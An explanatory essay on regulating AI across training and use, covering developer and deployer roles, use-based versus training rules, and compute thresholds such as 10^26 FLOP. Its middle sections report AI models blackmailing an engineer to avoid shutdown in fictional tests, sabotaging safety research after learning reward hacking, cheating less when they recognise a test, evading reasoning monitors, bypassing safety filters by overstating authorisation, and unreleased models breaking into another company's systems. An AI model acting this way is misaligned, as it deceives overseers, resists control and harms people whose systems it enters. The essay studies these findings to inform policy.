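# Regulating AI in training and in use: what a lifecycle framework must cover

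## What are the stages of an AI system's life, and who is responsible at each?

Engineers and lawmakers call the stages of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, from gathering data to switching the system off, its lifecycle. Laws can apply at any stage. A legislature might restrict the data that a company trains on, require tests before release, ban certain uses, or require organisations that use AI to watch for errors. A lifecycle framework is a body of rules that covers more than one stage. "Training" here means the computation through which a model learns from data, not the staff training in the use of AI that some laws require employers to provide.

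### Models, systems, developers and deployers

A model is a trained network. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how strongly each part of the network affects the next. Training sets these weights. A system combines a model with the software, instructions and safeguards through which people use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access.

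The same model can be used in systems with quite different limits. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two products from the American developer Anthropic that run on the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Testing Fable therefore shows what the public can get the model to do, but it gives less information about what someone could do with stolen weights.

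The companies involved also need separate names. Suppose a software firm sells employers a tool that ranks job applications. The firm has no model of its own, so it pays an AI company for access to a general-purpose model. It then writes instructions for scoring a CV, adds a screen for recruiters, and sells the result to a supermarket chain. The AI company is the developer, because it trained the model. The supermarket is the deployer, because it uses the system in its own work. The software firm is the maker of the system. Under the EU's AI Act, the software firm would be the "provider" of the system and the AI company the "provider" of the model. If the software firm substantially retrained the model on past hiring decisions, it would become a developer as well. Some companies have several of these roles. According to LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy*, Google supplies data and computing power,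 develops models and offers finished applications.

The job applicants have none of these roles, though the tool may lead to their rejection. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) puts such people in a separate category in *Appendix A* to its guidance on AI risk. The category covers individuals and communities that a system affects, whether or not they interact with it.

### Where the lifecycle idea comes from

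Product safety law worked this way long before AI. A regulator of medical devices wants to know how the manufacturer designed a device, how it performed in tests, and what happened to patients once it was on sale, since a fault can be introduced or discovered at any of these stages. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates such devices, now divides the life of an AI product into seven phases, from planning and design to evaluating real-world performance.

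The best-known general version is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide that adapts a scheme from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It also has seven stages: plan and design; collect and process data; build and use model; verify and validate; deploy and use; operate and monitor; and use or impacted by, which covers users and everyone else the system affects. *Audience* (2023), the chapter that sets out this lifecycle, now carries a notice that NIST is revising the framework.

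NIST wrote the framework for all kinds of AI and published it two months after ChatGPT was released. For a modern general-purpose model, the "build and use model" stage covers months of work and several quite different decisions, so it helps to divide it further.

### From data to a tested model

Developers first decide what the model will learn from. They and their data workers collect text, images and code, mostly from the internet, then remove duplicates and filter out some of the harmful material. They can also let in private records, copyrighted work or instructions for making weapons. LawAI recounts that Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, scraped billions of photographs from platforms such as Facebook and settled a lawsuit over the practice for $50 million. The developer and its data suppliers are the ones who can keep such material out, and they need to do so before training,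 because deleting a photograph from a dataset doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. In egregious cases, the US Federal Trade Commission has ordered companies to delete whole models.

The next stage is pre-training, in which the model works through an enormous body of examples, typically by predicting the next piece of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after its errors. For a leading model this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge but little polish. The developer decides how large the model will be and how much computing power to use, but it can't fully control which abilities emerge, and some of them may be dangerous. Hardly anyone else can intervene. A cloud company that rents out the chips meters its customers' use closely,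 so it is the outsider most likely to notice a very large run.

Post-training shapes the base model's behaviour and skills. Developers show it worked examples, reward answers that human raters prefer, or reward answers that a computer verifies as correct, as in mathematics and programming. At this stage they decide what the model will refuse and how it will treat a user who is wrong. A badly chosen reward produces a model whose answers score well without being right. The developer again has nearly all the means to prevent such faults, though a company that later retrains the model can undo the developer's work or introduce new faults.

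Few developers publish the details of a training run. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) does so for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. The model with 32 billion weights spent about 47 days in pre-training, on up to 1,024 chips, and about nine in post-training. Those nine days included running the first step with four different settings side by side, testing the results and choosing among them. At $2 per chip-hour, the whole run would cost $2.75 million, compared with hundreds of millions for a leading system. The team released its data, code and logs, along with its checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Checkpoints let outsiders see how a model changed as it was trained, but most companies release at most the finished model.

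Developers usually alternate between training and testing until the results satisfy them, then decide whether the model is fit for release and with what safeguards. Test results depend heavily on which version of the model the testers get. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 distinguishes snapshots from different points in training and a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. The company gives outside evaluators versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both, because a model that refuses to discuss nerve gas may still contain detailed information about it. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it looks. Developers can reduce this problem by letting independent people check the work, and NIST recommends separating those who build a model from those who verify it.

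### From internal use to retirement

A company can use a model internally before anyone outside has seen it. Anthropic reported "extensive internal use" of Claude Mythos 5 before its release in June 2026. At this stage, the developer decides which tasks the model gets and which files and tools it can access, and a mistake may put the company's own code or security at risk. When Anthropic monitored internal use of the later Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. Only Anthropic was in a position to find these cases and publish them, which it chose to do.

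At release, a developer makes a model or system available to others, and its main choice is whether to keep the weights on its own computers or publish them for download. If it keeps them, customers send requests to the developer, which can still add filters, block users or withdraw the model. Publishing the weights helps researchers and smaller companies, but users can then remove safeguards and run the model unmonitored, and the developer cannot recall it. Preventing harm is then largely up to others.

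Someone then builds the model into a product. In the hiring example this is the software firm, which chooses the model's instructions, the data it receives and what a recruiter can do with a score. If the instructions favour candidates without gaps in their employment, the tool will mark down people who took time off to raise children, however well the developer trained the model.

During operation, the deployer has most of the knowledge. NIST observes that developers often lack information about how others will use their system, and that deployers may miss risks specific to their own use. The supermarket knows which jobs it is filling and whether its managers ever question a ranking. It can also see when the tool becomes less accurate. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) separates two causes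 of this decline. The inputs may change, as when a recession brings in applicants of a kind the tool has rarely processed; automatic monitoring can often detect this. Or the right answer may change, because the job has changed and the old signs of a good candidate no longer predict who will do it well. To detect that, the supermarket would have to find out how the people it hired performed, which is slower and costs more.

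Updates may come from any of the three companies. Afdideh and colleagues count 48 techniques for adapting an existing model. Some retrain all its weights, others connect it to a new collection of documents, and a few can substantially change its behaviour with very little computing. Fixing one problem can cause another, since a model trained on new material may lose old abilities. Whoever makes the change is best placed to test it, but the software firm may not know that the developer has replaced the model its product runs on.

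Retirement gets the least attention of any stage. Somebody has to notice when a system no longer does its job, and *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) lists staff who can make that judgement among the things government agencies need before they adopt AI. A developer that hosts its own model can shut it down for everybody, including deployers who still depend on it. If the weights have been downloaded, each holder decides when to stop using them, so old versions with known faults can stay in use for years.

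### Why the stages overlap

In practice, the stages do not always follow the order listed. After releasing Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues continued their best post-training run for another 21 days and published the result as Olmo 3.1. The extra training lasted more than twice as long as the original post-training, although it used fewer chips. A duty that applied only to training before the first release would not have covered it.

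Developers also use released models to train new ones. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the Chinese company DeepSeek used the outputs of its reasoning model R1 to fine-tune other models, one of them at a reported cost of about $10,000, and some researchers have needed as few as 1,000 examples. A developer can also use a teacher that someone else owns, without the owner's consent. Anthropic added filters to Claude Fable 5 that are meant to detect attempts at distillation, so a safeguard in one company's product is partly a control on how other developers train their models.

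This makes it hard to assign responsibility by stage alone. Under the legal principle of the "least-cost avoider", liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply and effectively. LawAI applies it to a system that gives a user plausible but false medical advice. The developer could have trained the model to be more careful, the company behind the application could have added warnings, the platform that spread the advice could have labelled it, and the user could have checked it. Reasonable people will disagree about which of these would have cost least, so the principle is more useful for framing the question of liability than for settling it. According to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), developers themselves combine safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring so that the failure of one does less harm.

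### Three kinds of rule

Rules about AI, like rules about medicines, can govern how a product is made, what the finished product must be or do, or how people may use it. A drug company, for example, must keep its factory clean, its pills must contain what the label lists, and some of them require a prescription.

AI law includes rules on how a system is made, on the finished product, and on how it is used, and LawAI collects many examples. Illinois requires consent before a company collects biometric data such as face scans, which limits what facial recognition developers can train on. A maximum error rate for a diagnostic system would be a rule on the finished product, as is California's requirement that generative AI come with the means to watermark its output. Several American cities forbid their police to use facial recognition, regardless of how well it works or how it was trained. The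 EU AI Act contains rules of all three kinds. The categories can also overlap. A bill proposed in Tennessee would make it a felony to train a language model to give people emotional support, which restricts training in order to prevent a use.

For the hiring tool, a rule on development might require the developer to record where the tool's data came from. A rule on the finished product might limit how much the tool's rankings can differ between equally qualified men and women. A rule on use might forbid the supermarket from rejecting anyone without a human decision. An inspector could check the product rule by running test applications through the tool, and the use rule by visiting the supermarket. To check the development rule, the inspector would need evidence from inside the developer about events that may have ended a year before the supermarket bought the tool.

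## Why should regulation reach training, and not only use?

Gathering evidence inside a developer takes time and money, and developers have trade secrets to protect. A legislature could avoid these difficulties by leaving training alone and regulating only what people do with AI. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) treat the choice between regulating models and regulating their uses as central to policy on the most advanced AI.

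### The case for regulating uses alone

An AI model harms very few people until someone uses it, for example when a bank wrongly refuses a loan, a fraudster sends a convincing email or a recruiter discards a good application. The same model may screen job applicants for a supermarket and write birthday poems, but only the screening can keep someone from getting a job. A rule on hiring decisions addresses that harm directly, while a rule on the model would also burden harmless uses.

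Much of the necessary law already exists. An employer can't excuse unlawful discrimination by pointing out that a program ranked the candidates. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that identity fraud and the distribution of child sexual abuse material are crimes with or without AI. The agencies that enforce these laws also know their fields. A bank supervisor can recognise an unfair lending decision without knowing how the model was trained, whereas a regulator of training would need technical expertise that governments mostly lack.

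Rules on training would also apply to research. If the law had required an approved safety assessment before every training run, the Olmo 3 team would have needed four just to choose the settings for the first step of post-training. A company with billions in revenue can afford these assessments more easily than a non-profit laboratory or a start-up. Advocates of use-based rules therefore want developers to be free to experiment without licences or detailed technical standards.

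Training methods also change faster than statutes, so rules based on them can become outdated, while laws against fraud still apply however a model is trained. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The governor vetoed it in September, the same month OpenAI introduced o1. That model improved on its predecessors mainly through reinforcement learning (training by reward) and longer reasoning before each answer, rather than a much larger training run. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and programming, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill would almost certainly not have covered it.

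Even perfect training rules would leave a lot undone, because safety often depends on the systems and processes around a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan make this point, though they don't favor regulating use alone. They would mainly regulate large developers as companies, with rules on models and uses in a supporting role.

They also doubt that regulating uses is cheap. Their main example is HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and many business users to write risk management plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected someone's access to jobs, loans, insurance and other services. The bill defined a "decision" so broadly that an employer might have needed an assessment just to advertise a vacancy on social media, where an algorithm determines who sees the ad. Businesses would also have had to answer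 technical questions about AI systems that even expert researchers might struggle with.

The advertising example is an argument against one badly drafted bill. A narrower law could cover the hiring decision and leave the advertisement alone, but the technical questions are harder to resolve through better drafting. A supermarket can't answer for properties that a model acquired when someone else trained it, and Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that users generally can't detect such properties or deal with them competently. In some cases the users are the potential victims, and a rule on how people use a system makes little sense as protection against one that defrauds them.

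There are four main arguments for regulating training as well as use. First, some harm occurs before a model is released. Second, training creates some dangerous properties that tests on the finished model miss. Third, nobody can recall a model's weights once they are released. Fourth, a developer can fix a problem once that thousands of deployers would otherwise each have to fix. These arguments are not equally strong, and they don't all support the same kind of rule.

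### Harm before release

In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models got past their restrictions during an internal security test and broke into some systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *阿莫迪让AI自己“长”出道德，终于见效了？* (2026) on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. The models had no customers at the time, so rules for customers would not have applied.

A model can also leave the company without anyone deciding to release it. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an essay from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), describes two ways a developer might end up with a dangerous model. Researchers might build one on purpose to study safety methods, much as some virologists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Or a company might try to build a more capable model and discover the danger only when it runs its own tests. The company would probably not release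 either model, but a thief could steal the weights or a careless employee could leak them. The essay cites the unintended spread of Meta's LLaMA model as a precedent. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the further risk that thieves might steal a training technique and use it to build their own models.

An advocate of use-based rules has a fair reply to much of this. Running a model in a test is a use of it, and breaking into another company's computers is a crime whoever does it. If a developer set an unreleased model to trade on financial markets, a law on trading could cover that too. Many companies that train no models also have weak security. Harm before release is a good reason to apply the law inside the developer, including rules on security and internal use, but it isn't yet a reason to regulate how the developer trains.

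### Dangerous properties that tests on the finished model can miss

The case for regulating training depends on what training does to a model. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, took models that had already been through safety training and fine-tuned them, which means training them further on a small, specialised dataset. The dataset contained about 6,000 programming requests, each with an answer that included a security flaw and no warning about it. The resulting models wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also gave toxic and hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. On a set of questions selected by the researchers, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. Researchers call this misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims or behaves in ways its developer did not intend. *Re-Emergent Misalignment*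 (2025), a follow-up study, reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

In the comparison datasets, neither secure code nor insecure code presented as educational had this effect. So the flaws in the code can't have been the whole cause. The context also mattered, perhaps the difference between helping a student and quietly harming a customer.

The result is good evidence that narrow training can produce a broad fault that its designers might not think to look for. But the researchers had built the dataset for the experiment, and ordinary questions were enough to expose the fault, so the result is not evidence that a competent tester would miss it.

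In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied training closer to commercial practice. Reward hacking is cheating in which a model earns its training reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, gave a model information about such tricks, then trained it on programming tasks that they knew were exploitable, taken from Anthropic's real training process. As the model learned to cheat, its behaviour also got worse in tests on other subjects. When the researchers asked it to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs.

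The researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training, based on chat conversations. Afterwards it behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in some tasks as an agent, using software tools on its own. A regulator who tested the model only in conversation would have passed it. The experiment can't show how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers supplied the tricks and picked the vulnerable tasks.

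*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from commercial models. It describes how Anthropic dealt with a fault in its Claude 4 models. Anthropic's researchers had placed models in fictional dilemmas where an agent could get its way by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to prevent its own shutdown. Models from several companies sometimes acted unethically. Kutasov and colleagues attribute Claude's behaviour largely to a gap in its training. Nearly all of Anthropic's safety training at the time consisted of chat conversations without tools, which had been enough for a chatbot but did not prepare the model to work as an agent.

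The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on cases like those in the test. Claude generated the scenarios, and the researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not misbehave. The average rate of misbehaviour across three tests, covering blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime, fell only from 22% to 15%. The researchers then produced new answers in which the assistant was more likely to discuss its ethical reasons, and training on these reduced the rate to about 3%. With nearly three times as much data, it fell to about 1%.

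Training on test-like cases almost eliminated misbehaviour on the test itself, but did not reduce it in held-out audits, which are automated assessments in situations that the training was not designed around. In a quite different dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the model never has to resist a temptation itself. Training on this dataset produced the same improvement on the original test with about one twenty-eighth as much data. Of the models that the team compared, the one trained this way also had the best overall result in a broader assessment.

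The same pattern appeared in a product, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic had trained it on artificial dilemmas resembling those used in tests, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But Kutasov and colleagues report that in situations very different from those dilemmas, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models.

A regulator who tested Sonnet 4.5 for blackmail when it came out would have found almost none. Whether that was reassuring depended on how the model had been trained, because Anthropic had already trained it on similar cases. An examiner who knew this would have looked for misbehaviour elsewhere, which someone with only the model would have had no particular reason to do. Kutasov and colleagues call this way of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect but doesn't remove much of it. A developer's remedy can therefore make a test misleading,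 and only somebody who knows about the remedy can allow for that.

Published safety scores raise the same difficulty. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the released product, did so 48% of the time, and OpenAI reported a rate of 0% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it. The company explained which tests it had constructed after training, and how one test, which offers the model a tempting chance to misbehave, related to the training and to the incident. It also cautioned that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Readers need this information to judge how much weight to give a score of 0%.

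Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised that it was being tested and sometimes told the researchers so. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's pre-release audit of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. Using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language, the researchers found cases in which the model apparently took its situation for a test without mentioning it. Evaluators who could read only the model's answers would have had no direct sign of this.

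The trend continued in November 2026 with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra, and says that in some tests the new model is better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a critical review of the card, concludes that unless OpenAI changes course, people should assume that future Astra models always know when they are being tested. That goes well beyond the card's findings, because more visible signs don't establish how often a model recognises tests, or that it behaves differently when it does.

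There is a little evidence on the second question. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task they were known to cheat on, with and without an added sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. The sentence made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and the sentence was a much plainer hint than most tests contain. Still, the drop from 34% to 7% is large, and if models like this one can recognise ordinary tests even some of the time, the results will make them look better than they are.

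Tests can also give unclear results because the model cheats. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. The result depended heavily on how METR detected and counted cheating, and it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. METR had good access for an outside evaluator, including a version of the model without guardrails and the model's unedited reasoning, but OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its summary before publication.

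The evidence is mixed, but a fix aimed at a test can carry over to other situations, at least for faults that researchers already know how to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten known faults, including deception, flattery and compliance with attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. The agents proposed training methods and tested them on public benchmarks. The best methods also reduced the faults on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger.

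Better tools for examining models might also reduce the need for information about training. In one set of trials, automated auditors using the translation tool of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model without seeing its training data. If this became reliable, a regulator could learn much of what it needed from the finished model. But the regulator would need access to the model's internal activity, which a deployer that rents a model doesn't have.

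One can also doubt how much any of this matters yet. In November 2025 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that most current models seemed pretty well aligned and that the worry was about future ones. A year later the tone at Anthropic had changed somewhat. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) mentions AI systems carrying out cyberattacks on real people and systems, and trying to cover up actions that their instructions did not allow. Lindsey also expects that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at thinking this way than earlier Claude models.

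A modest form of the claim holds. Tests on a finished model miss some faults, and someone who knows how the developer trained the model has a better idea of where to look for them. Nobody has shown how many serious faults these tests miss, and the most detailed findings come from the companies that made the models.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't correct faults in the copies that other people hold or stop them from removing the safeguards. Researchers have removed safeguards using a few examples of harmful answers, which could cost as little as $200, according to CFG. Anyone with the skill to ask for it can then get whatever dangerous knowledge the model acquired during training.

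This argument most naturally supports a check before publication. Someone who opposes rules on training could accept such a check, just as someone who opposes rules on laboratory research can accept that a new drug needs approval before sale. Justifying rules on training takes further reasons. If tests on the finished model can miss a serious fault, the check needs information about how the developer trained it. And if someone steals the weights before publication, the model is never checked.

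Some dangers are also cheaper to address before training than after it. Suppose a developer plans to publish a model's weights and learns, after months of training, that the model contains dangerous knowledge about making pathogens. Teaching it to refuse won't solve the problem, because a user can remove the safeguards for a few hundred dollars. The developer can retrain at great expense, cancel the release, or convince itself that the risk is acceptable. It would have had cheaper options while it was still choosing the data. This is a good reason to assess a model early if its weights will be published. The reason is much weaker for a product such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI can change at any time.

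### Correcting a fault once

Kutasov and colleagues describe a correction that a developer can make with little effort. They added descriptions of software tools to existing chat exercises from Claude's safety training. The users' requests stayed the same, and the tools were of no help with them. Even so, these additions, together with more varied instructions, substantially reduced misbehaviour when the model worked as an agent. When a developer makes a change like this before release, every business that builds on the model benefits without having to know about it.

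Otherwise, each of those businesses has to discover the fault, then design, test and maintain a filter. Large banks might manage. The software firm that sells the hiring tool may have only a handful of engineers, and it can't retrain a model that it rents. When a law makes deployers account for such things anyway, as Texas's HB 1709 does, they face a great deal of paperwork about matters they don't control. Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that if hundreds of millions of people and organisations depend on one system, an attack on a single weakness could make countless products fail.

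Duties on developers can spare deployers a lot of duplicated work, but they don't replace deployers' own checks, for two reasons. First, many faults arise downstream, where only the people there can correct them. If the software firm tells its tool to prefer candidates without gaps in their employment, the developer will probably never find out. Second, a developer's correction may not work everywhere. The safety training that was sufficient for Claude as a chatbot was insufficient for Claude as an agent, so a deployer with an unusual use can't assume that the developer's correction covers it.

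### What kind of training rule the evidence supports

Even if all four claims are true, it does not follow that the law should tell developers how to train their models. Lindsey writes that alignment training, the part of training meant to give a model good aims and conduct, often generalises poorly. Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. For example, Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse in one of their fictional dilemmas when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

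If a model's good behaviour in one setting often fails to carry over to another, a regulator has less reason to trust a final test. But the regulator also has less reason to trust any particular training method, because even Anthropic, which has far more experience than any legislature, can't be sure in advance how widely a method will work.

If a law had required developers to train their models on examples of refusing to commit blackmail, both the version of Sonnet 4 that still misbehaved 15% of the time and the version that misbehaved 3% of the time would have complied. Their training answers differed in how well they explained the refusal, which is difficult to define in a statute. Results from the advice dataset depended just as much on detail. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's published principles for the model. When the researchers left out the rewriting,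 misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%.

The order and combination of training steps also matter. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models given identical alignment training could end up with different values if they had first been trained on documents discussing different principles for them to follow. In the two experiments that 虎嗅网 describes, adding this earlier stage reduced misbehaviour from 68% to 5% and from 54% to 7%. An official who checked only the alignment training would have found no difference between two models with different values.

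Betley and colleagues' comparison is evidence against banning certain training data, since insecure code was harmful in one context and apparently harmless in another, and a security course needs examples of insecure code. In experiments on "subliminal learning", models even picked up another model's traits from data with no visible connection to them. Some effective remedies would also look wrong to a legislator. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that when they told the model during training that exploiting the flawed tasks was acceptable, it kept cheating at those tasks but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. A law against encouraging models to cheat could have prohibited this remedy.

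Any required method would also become outdated quickly. In the study by Chen and colleagues, AI agents trained a model for about 30 minutes at a time, checked the result and tried again. Their best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. When developers can find better methods that fast, a statute that requires last year's method could make models less safe.

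The evidence much more strongly supports duties to record, assess and disclose. An examiner could use a record of the training to check whether the developer had trained on cases similar to the tests, which was the fact that changed the meaning of Sonnet 4.5's blackmail score. Assessment during training, in settings unlike the training data, might reveal a fault while it is still easy to correct. Disclosure to outside evaluators would let them choose tests that the developer had not trained for. None of these duties requires a legislature to know which method works. They would also burden research less than a licence, since a careful developer keeps most of these records for its own purposes, as Kutasov and colleagues evidently did.

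These duties have weaknesses. A record is useful only to someone who can interpret it. Before Betley and colleagues published their results, an inspector who found 6,000 flawed programming answers might have worried only about software security. The law could also give developers a reason not to look for faults, as Ball and Ramakrishnan warn it would if it applied only to models with known dangerous properties. A duty to assess should therefore apply before anyone knows what the assessment will find.

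Those who would restrict development itself make a more basic objection, that a company could record a danger, assess it accurately, disclose it and carry on. CFG wants states to decide which systems are too risky to build, and to require guarantees of safety before development begins. The experiments on training do not settle whether any systems are too risky to build, but they suggest that a developer of a very capable model could not honestly guarantee safety today, because it could not be sure that good behaviour would carry over to new situations. Requiring a guarantee would then amount to banning the development of such models, which some supporters of the requirement would welcome.

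A legislature that wants a rule stronger than disclosure but short of a ban could forbid further development or release of a model until the developer has dealt with a serious fault, in whatever way it chooses. The rule would still depend on tests to show when the fault was gone. For Claude's blackmail problem, the law would have let Anthropic choose which of its datasets to use but required it to tell the examiner about the 10,000 practice cases. The examiner would have needed to test for something other than blackmail.

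## Which models and developers should training rules cover?

Duties to record and assess training have to begin when training does, so a developer needs to know beforehand whether those duties apply. Developers can't apply the most natural tests, such as whether a model gives useful advice on making pathogens or how many users it has, before the model exists. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from LawAI, points out that developers can estimate the computing power for a training run in advance but can generally measure capabilities only afterwards.

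Lawmakers have relied mainly on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used to train a model, to decide which models to cover. More compute has generally produced more capable models, and more capable models can do more harm, so a compute threshold serves as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk.

### Estimating compute before training

The estimate requires two numbers that the developer chooses: the number of active parameters (N) and the number of tokens in the training data (D). Parameters here are the model's weights, and the active ones are those used to process each piece of text, which in some models are only a fraction of the total. A token is a short word or part of a longer one.

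When a token passes through the network, each active weight multiplies an incoming number, and the computer adds the result to a running total. That makes two operations per weight. The training algorithm then compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next and works backwards from the error. For each weight it makes two calculations: how the error depends on the incoming number, which it needs for correcting earlier layers, and how the error depends on the weight itself. Each takes another multiplication and addition, so the backward pass costs four operations per weight. The total is six per weight per token:

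C ≈ 6 × N × D

Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 300 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens of data. The estimated training compute is 6 × (3 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, sets its threshold at 10^26. The planned model would use 3.6 times the EU threshold but only 36% of California's. To reach 10^26 in pre-training alone, the developer would need to train the same model on almost 56 trillion tokens.

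The formula leaves out some arithmetic, notably the work of relating distant tokens in a long passage, so a developer whose plan falls close to a threshold would need to measure more carefully. Outsiders can make a rough check from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. The research group Epoch AI estimates some totals this way, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*.

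### What the 10^26 line misses

In 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, provisionally set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP of training compute, above which developers had to report to the government. The most capable models at the time had used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP or less, so no one yet knew what models above the threshold could do. California's SB 53 later adopted the same threshold.

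*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, stayed below the threshold of 10^26 training operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, added that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. A forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), quotes the further statement that many of the models used "considerably less" and relays Anthropic's clarification that the figures include post-training.

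A rule that covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations would therefore miss some of the most capable models in the world, though it might still cover their developer. SB 53 places some duties on the company and others on each model above the threshold, so a single very large model would bring Anthropic under the law, but its smaller models would not be subject to every duty. A rival that built only efficient models below the threshold could avoid the law entirely.

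Kaplan's statement covers only "most" models, and someone replying to backslashN's post pointed out that the largest, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more compute. Kaplan also didn't say that any model was below 10^25, so his statement gives no reason to think that they fall below the European threshold. Other companies may also train differently. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as reported by Our World in Data, is about 9.4 × 10^26, more than nine times California's threshold. About half of the notable models in Epoch's database have no compute figure, and many of those are the newest leading ones, so a regulator would have to get the numbers from the developers.

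### What counts as training compute

Whether a model is covered can also depend on which computation counts toward the threshold. SB 53 includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that the developer makes. The preamble to the EU Act includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, meaning training examples that a model writes.

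Such details matter for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces attempts and then learns from them. Producing a token takes about 2N operations, because there is no backward pass. Suppose the developer of the 300-billion-parameter model has it write 80 trillion tokens of attempts at programming and mathematics, then trains it on the best quarter. Writing the attempts takes 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and training on the selected ones takes 3.6 × 10^25. With pre-training, the total is 1.2 × 10^26, which is above California's threshold. If the developer counted only weight updates as training and left out the writing, the total would be 7.2 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. A statute should explicitly count all the attempts, including the discarded ones.

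Developers also have simpler ways to report a smaller compute total. Epoch counts a combined multiply-and-add as two operations, and a developer that counted it as one would halve its total. Epoch also makes no adjustment for numerical precision, so a low-precision calculation counts the same as a high-precision one, although it uses fewer resources. Either convention can work if everybody uses it. A developer might also split one long run into several short ones and treat each as a new model, so the count has to be cumulative.

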